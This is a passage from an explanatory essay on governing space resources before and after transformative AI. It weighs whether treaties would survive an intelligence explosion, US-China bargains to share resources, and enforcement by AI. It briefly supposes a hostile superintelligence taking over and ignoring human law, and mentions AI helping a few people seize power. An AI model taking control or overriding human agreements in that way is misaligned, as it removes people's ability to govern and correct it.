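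But he also thinks that people worry too much about rule by a few rich owners. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls this outcome a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all. He writes that even then ordinary people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. At worst, he says, they would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. But they would then depend on a donor's generosity and have no right to a share.

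*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping property rights and other liberal institutions by comparing present fears with those of Karl Marx. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages rose and political power spread, partly because of the institutions he wanted to replace. The comparison is less reassuring if AI does most of the work, because workers won many of those gains while employers and armies needed them.

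Doubts about whether property rights will survive weaken some of the six rules more than others. A certificate for 12 stars is worthless if no court or government will enforce it, but someone whose machines already surround a star can keep it without anyone's recognition, as long as the machines obey. People who expect property rights to collapse therefore have more reason to race for physical control and less reason to agree to wait for a share.

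## Whether rules made now would still count after transformative AI

Any plan to reserve or divide space resources assumes that promises made before transformative AI would still be binding afterwards. Critics doubt this, and some people who work on space rules partly agree.

### The case for leaving it to later AI

The critics argue that rules made now would matter little in any of three outcomes. If superintelligent AI is hostile and takes over, it will ignore space law. If it does what people want, it can design better rules than today's lawyers can. If one country or company wins control of Earth first, no treaty will bind it. Davidson thinks one could win that control before anyone builds much in orbit.

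In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this kind of reasoning for some other problems, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people can, people's own searches make a difference only until that AI arrives. A critic of Moorhouse's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours made a similar point about Mars. Suppose a self-sustaining settlement there would take 80 years to build without advanced AI, and such AI arrives after 60. A hostile AI would wipe out the work, and a helpful one might redo it all within five years.

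The same critic listed outcomes besides these three, including a world where several countries have powerful AI systems that cannot agree with one another, and a long pause because nobody can make superintelligence safe. AI might also develop so slowly that quarrels over space damage cooperation on Earth first. Existing rules could matter in any of these cases.

Rules made now could also matter if AI is helpful, because it would be helping particular people. Someone who already held most of the solar system might never ask it for fair rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that people who seized power with the help of a moderately capable AI would also control the later, wiser systems that might have undone the damage.

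### What Moorhouse conceded

Moorhouse replied to the critic in the discussion under his profile. He agreed that space would probably matter greatly this century only if transformative AI arrived, and that making AI safe had to come first. He thought the disagreement was about how much early work on space rules would survive, and his answer was "probably not a ton". He still thought the chance of making a difference was above zero, and said that anyone sure it was zero should be just as sceptical of other efforts to improve governance before AI arrives.

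The critic replied that some kinds of work would survive better than others. A helpful superintelligence could quickly work out how to settle a star system and whether doing so would be good, but it might not make selfish people care about anyone else. This suggests that early work on space matters most when it changes who has a say or what they have promised, since later AI could most easily redo the search for an ideal rule.

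Moorhouse has since become more doubtful about treaties. When Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question him, one objected that treaties would mean nothing to a great power with a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but said the main case for working on space did not depend on them. He mentioned that orbital data centres might be important to AI development, and that some policies need no treaty.

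Responding to similar criticism of a project on the long-term future of space, Carson Ezell also thought specific regulations made before AGI would probably not matter much. Ezell expected the values of the leading space powers to matter more, and suggested using space to test institutions that might later govern AI.

### Negotiations take years

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that superintelligence might not make treaty negotiations much faster. An AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to decide whether to trust it, and parliaments whether to ratify it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that political terms last for years and that replacing a company's chief executive can take months or longer. Many of the people in charge when growth takes off will therefore have been in charge already. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative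 AI, argues that governments may run out of time if they wait for certainty, because the capacity to govern takes so long to build.

This reply is strongest if growth is too fast for states to negotiate a treaty in time but still leaves several powers able to enforce one. States could start negotiating after the growth began if industry doubled every five years, but they would need a treaty beforehand if it doubled every month. At that speed, one actor might also soon be strong enough to ignore the treaty.

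More time would not help if states were unwilling to agree. A commenter on *Space governance is not a cause area* pointed out that everyone in the field already knows anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, yet states have tested them anyway. The commenter thought space policy lacks coordination and enforcement more than awareness.

### A bargain before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it. In their example, the United States and China agree that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

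Suppose a state values a share s of all resources at √s, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The state would settle for a guaranteed 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2. A rival that values resources the same way and has the other 80% chance would settle for 64%, since √0.64 = 0.8. Together they need 68% of the resources, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

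If both sides valued resources linearly, they would gain nothing from a deal, because each would demand a share equal to its chance of winning. Someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might value resources this way. But even that person would prefer a deal if racing were dangerous. If the race had a 10% risk of ending in a war that ruined everything, a side with a 20% chance of winning otherwise could expect only 18% of the resources on average, instead of 20%.

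There is also less to bargain over as the winner becomes clearer. These figures use the square-root rule for both sides:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Forethought's podcast discusses a 99% US share of launch capacity, which could make the United States the favourite to claim space resources. A rival that led in AI or manufacturing could build its own rockets, so the share does not amount to a 99% chance of winning. It would still give the United States less reason to seek insurance against losing.

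Overconfidence could prevent a deal even if the rivals' true chances are equal. Under the square-root rule, two rivals who each thought they had an 80% chance would each demand 64%, so they couldn't agree. Two equally confident rivals can agree only if each puts its own chance at 71% or less.

The bargain also does little for countries that have no chance of winning. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Other countries could get a share only if the two leading countries needed something they had, such as chip factories, or cared about them. A pact between the two could therefore prevent a race and still leave most of humanity with nothing.

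Preparing to bargain could make conflict more likely. Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, ask why governments subsidise research that could help their companies seize resources by force, even though international law makes governments liable for the damage. In their model, a government that strengthens its companies this way can push for better terms in a treaty banning such conflict. Announcing talks years in advance could therefore encourage states to strengthen their companies first, unless negotiators began with a freeze like the one in the Antarctic Treaty.

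### Whether the winner would keep its promise

A promise to share insures each side against losing, but once one side has won, it no longer needs that insurance. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise credible would be very challenging.

Even an unreliable promise could be worth having. Suppose the state with a 20% chance of winning signs a deal for 20% of the resources and would keep its word. If its rival would keep the deal with probability q, the deal is worth √0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8q) to that state, which is better than the gamble when q is above about 31%. However, a state that planned to break its promise if it won would lose nothing by signing, so a signature alone is weak evidence of good faith.

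The temptation to break the deal also depends on who wins, and would be much stronger for the underdog than for the favourite. If the favourite wins, it has to give up 20% of the resources and loses about 11% of the value it could have had. If the underdog wins, it has to give up 80% and loses about 55%.

AI might make promises easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could build a treaty's limits into their automated armed forces in a way each could check, or appoint an independent AI to enforce it. But these tools would have to be ready before it was clear who would win, because afterward the winner would have little reason to use them.

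Existing law might also matter if AI systems were trained to obey it. A treaty that was already part of a country's law could then restrain that country's AI. This is one of the better reasons to put promises in writing early, though the restraint would fail if the country's leaders could freely change the law or retrain the AI.

### Small precedents and enormous resources

The Outer Space Treaty is good evidence that an early rule can last. No state has left it in nearly sixty years. In 1969, after American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, Congress declared by law that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. But the treaty has required states to give up little that they could have used, since nobody could have profited from lunar territory. When companies became interested in mining, the United States interpreted the ban on appropriation as allowing mining. The treaty may have survived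 partly because it was vague enough for states to do what they wanted.

80,000 Hours compares early space rules to the United States constitution, which has lasted while the country's population has grown more than a hundredfold. But a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, and humanity's energy use would have to double forty-four times to match the Sun's output. Americans also had over two centuries to amend and reinterpret the text.

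Rules made for small quantities can fail when the quantities grow. Freedom to fish on the high seas made sense while fish seemed inexhaustible. As industrial fleets spread in the twentieth century, coastal states claimed wider and wider zones, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave them rights over fish up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that early decisions on asteroid mining could set precedents for much larger uses, but these may not be the precedents they want. If collecting 382 kilograms of Moon rock made it American property, a company could cite the same principle to claim all 73 million tonnes of an asteroid like Bennu, about 190 million times as much. A permissive rule covers larger quantities unless someone writes in a limit. Restrictions have to be enforced at every scale, which gets harder as the miner becomes more powerful.

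Governments may readily make promises about resources they do not expect to reach soon, but those promises might lose support as the resources came within reach. At a discount rate of 3% a year, something available in 200 years is worth 0.3% of its full value today. If AI made it available in 10 years, it would be worth 74%, about 275 times as much. A government that had signed because it was giving up almost nothing would then have a strong reason to reconsider. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether such agreements would last long enough to matter.

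### How early rules could do harm

Some early rules could be worse than none. 80,000 Hours warns that acting now might lock in a worse system than people could design later. Exploratory research is less risky than lobbying for a particular law, unless readers treat its tentative ideas as settled.

A rule that gives resources away is especially risky because owners would resist giving them back. A ban on settlement probes is easier to reverse, and governments could make it temporary from the start.

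Rules could also weaken the states that obey them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI regulation could favour countries that ignore it unless there is international agreement. The same would be true of limits on industry in space. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of equipment, but one obeys a limit that lets its equipment double only every two years, while the other's doubles every year. After six years, the country that obeyed would have 11% of their combined equipment. If more cautious governments were more likely to accept limits, power would shift to the less cautious ones. States could reduce this danger by accepting limits only if their rivals did too, and by suspending them if a rival broke them.

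### What to do under uncertainty

| Measure | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Backup launch companies and conditions in public contracts | Governments still rely on private launches |
| Shared tracking of spacecraft | States want warning of collisions or hostile acts |
| A clear ban on taking whole asteroids or filling whole orbits | Several states can still punish a violator |
| Approval for probes that could settle other stars | Governments still control launches when such probes become possible |
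| A pact between the United States and China to share resources | The winner is uncertain and would probably keep its word |
| A detailed law for dividing galaxies | Settlement comes soon, and the law survives the arrival of AI |

Governments have reasons to adopt the first two measures whatever they think about AI. Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend that the United States set contract conditions on competition and access to data while public demand still gives it influence (Bennett School, 2026). Backup launch companies would help in an ordinary commercial dispute, and would also make it harder for one company to control access to space during an industrial explosion.

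Many useful rules would not need worldwide agreement. An aerospace engineer who commented on Moorhouse's profile pointed out that the nineteen countries then in the Artemis Accords accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021. American licensing rules, or standards shared with a few partners, could therefore cover most launches without a UN treaty. But they would do little to restrain the United States if its government wanted to take the lead.

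The usefulness of a clearer ban on large-scale appropriation depends more on the forecast, but it would help if AI progress were slow or several powers stayed strong. MacAskill suggests in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that states should read the Outer Space Treaty in a way that makes "seizers keepers" clearly illegal. *The Weaponisation of Space and the Prospects for Insecurity Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that weak governance already lets countries and companies exploit legal ambiguity. A shared interpretation of the treaty would reduce that ambiguity.

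Requiring approval for settlement probes would matter only if such probes became possible while governments could still stop them, but states would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the requirement now. 80,000 Hours also suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch. People could then correct some mistakes, although states would have to agree on who could send the instructions.

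A pact to share resources and a law for dividing galaxies both depend on much more specific forecasts. The pact could still be worth attempting, because the chance to make it may disappear once a winner emerges. The details of dividing galaxies are less urgent. MacAskill suggests working out a good system in advance in case the present treaty breaks down, and researchers could do that without asking any government to adopt it yet.
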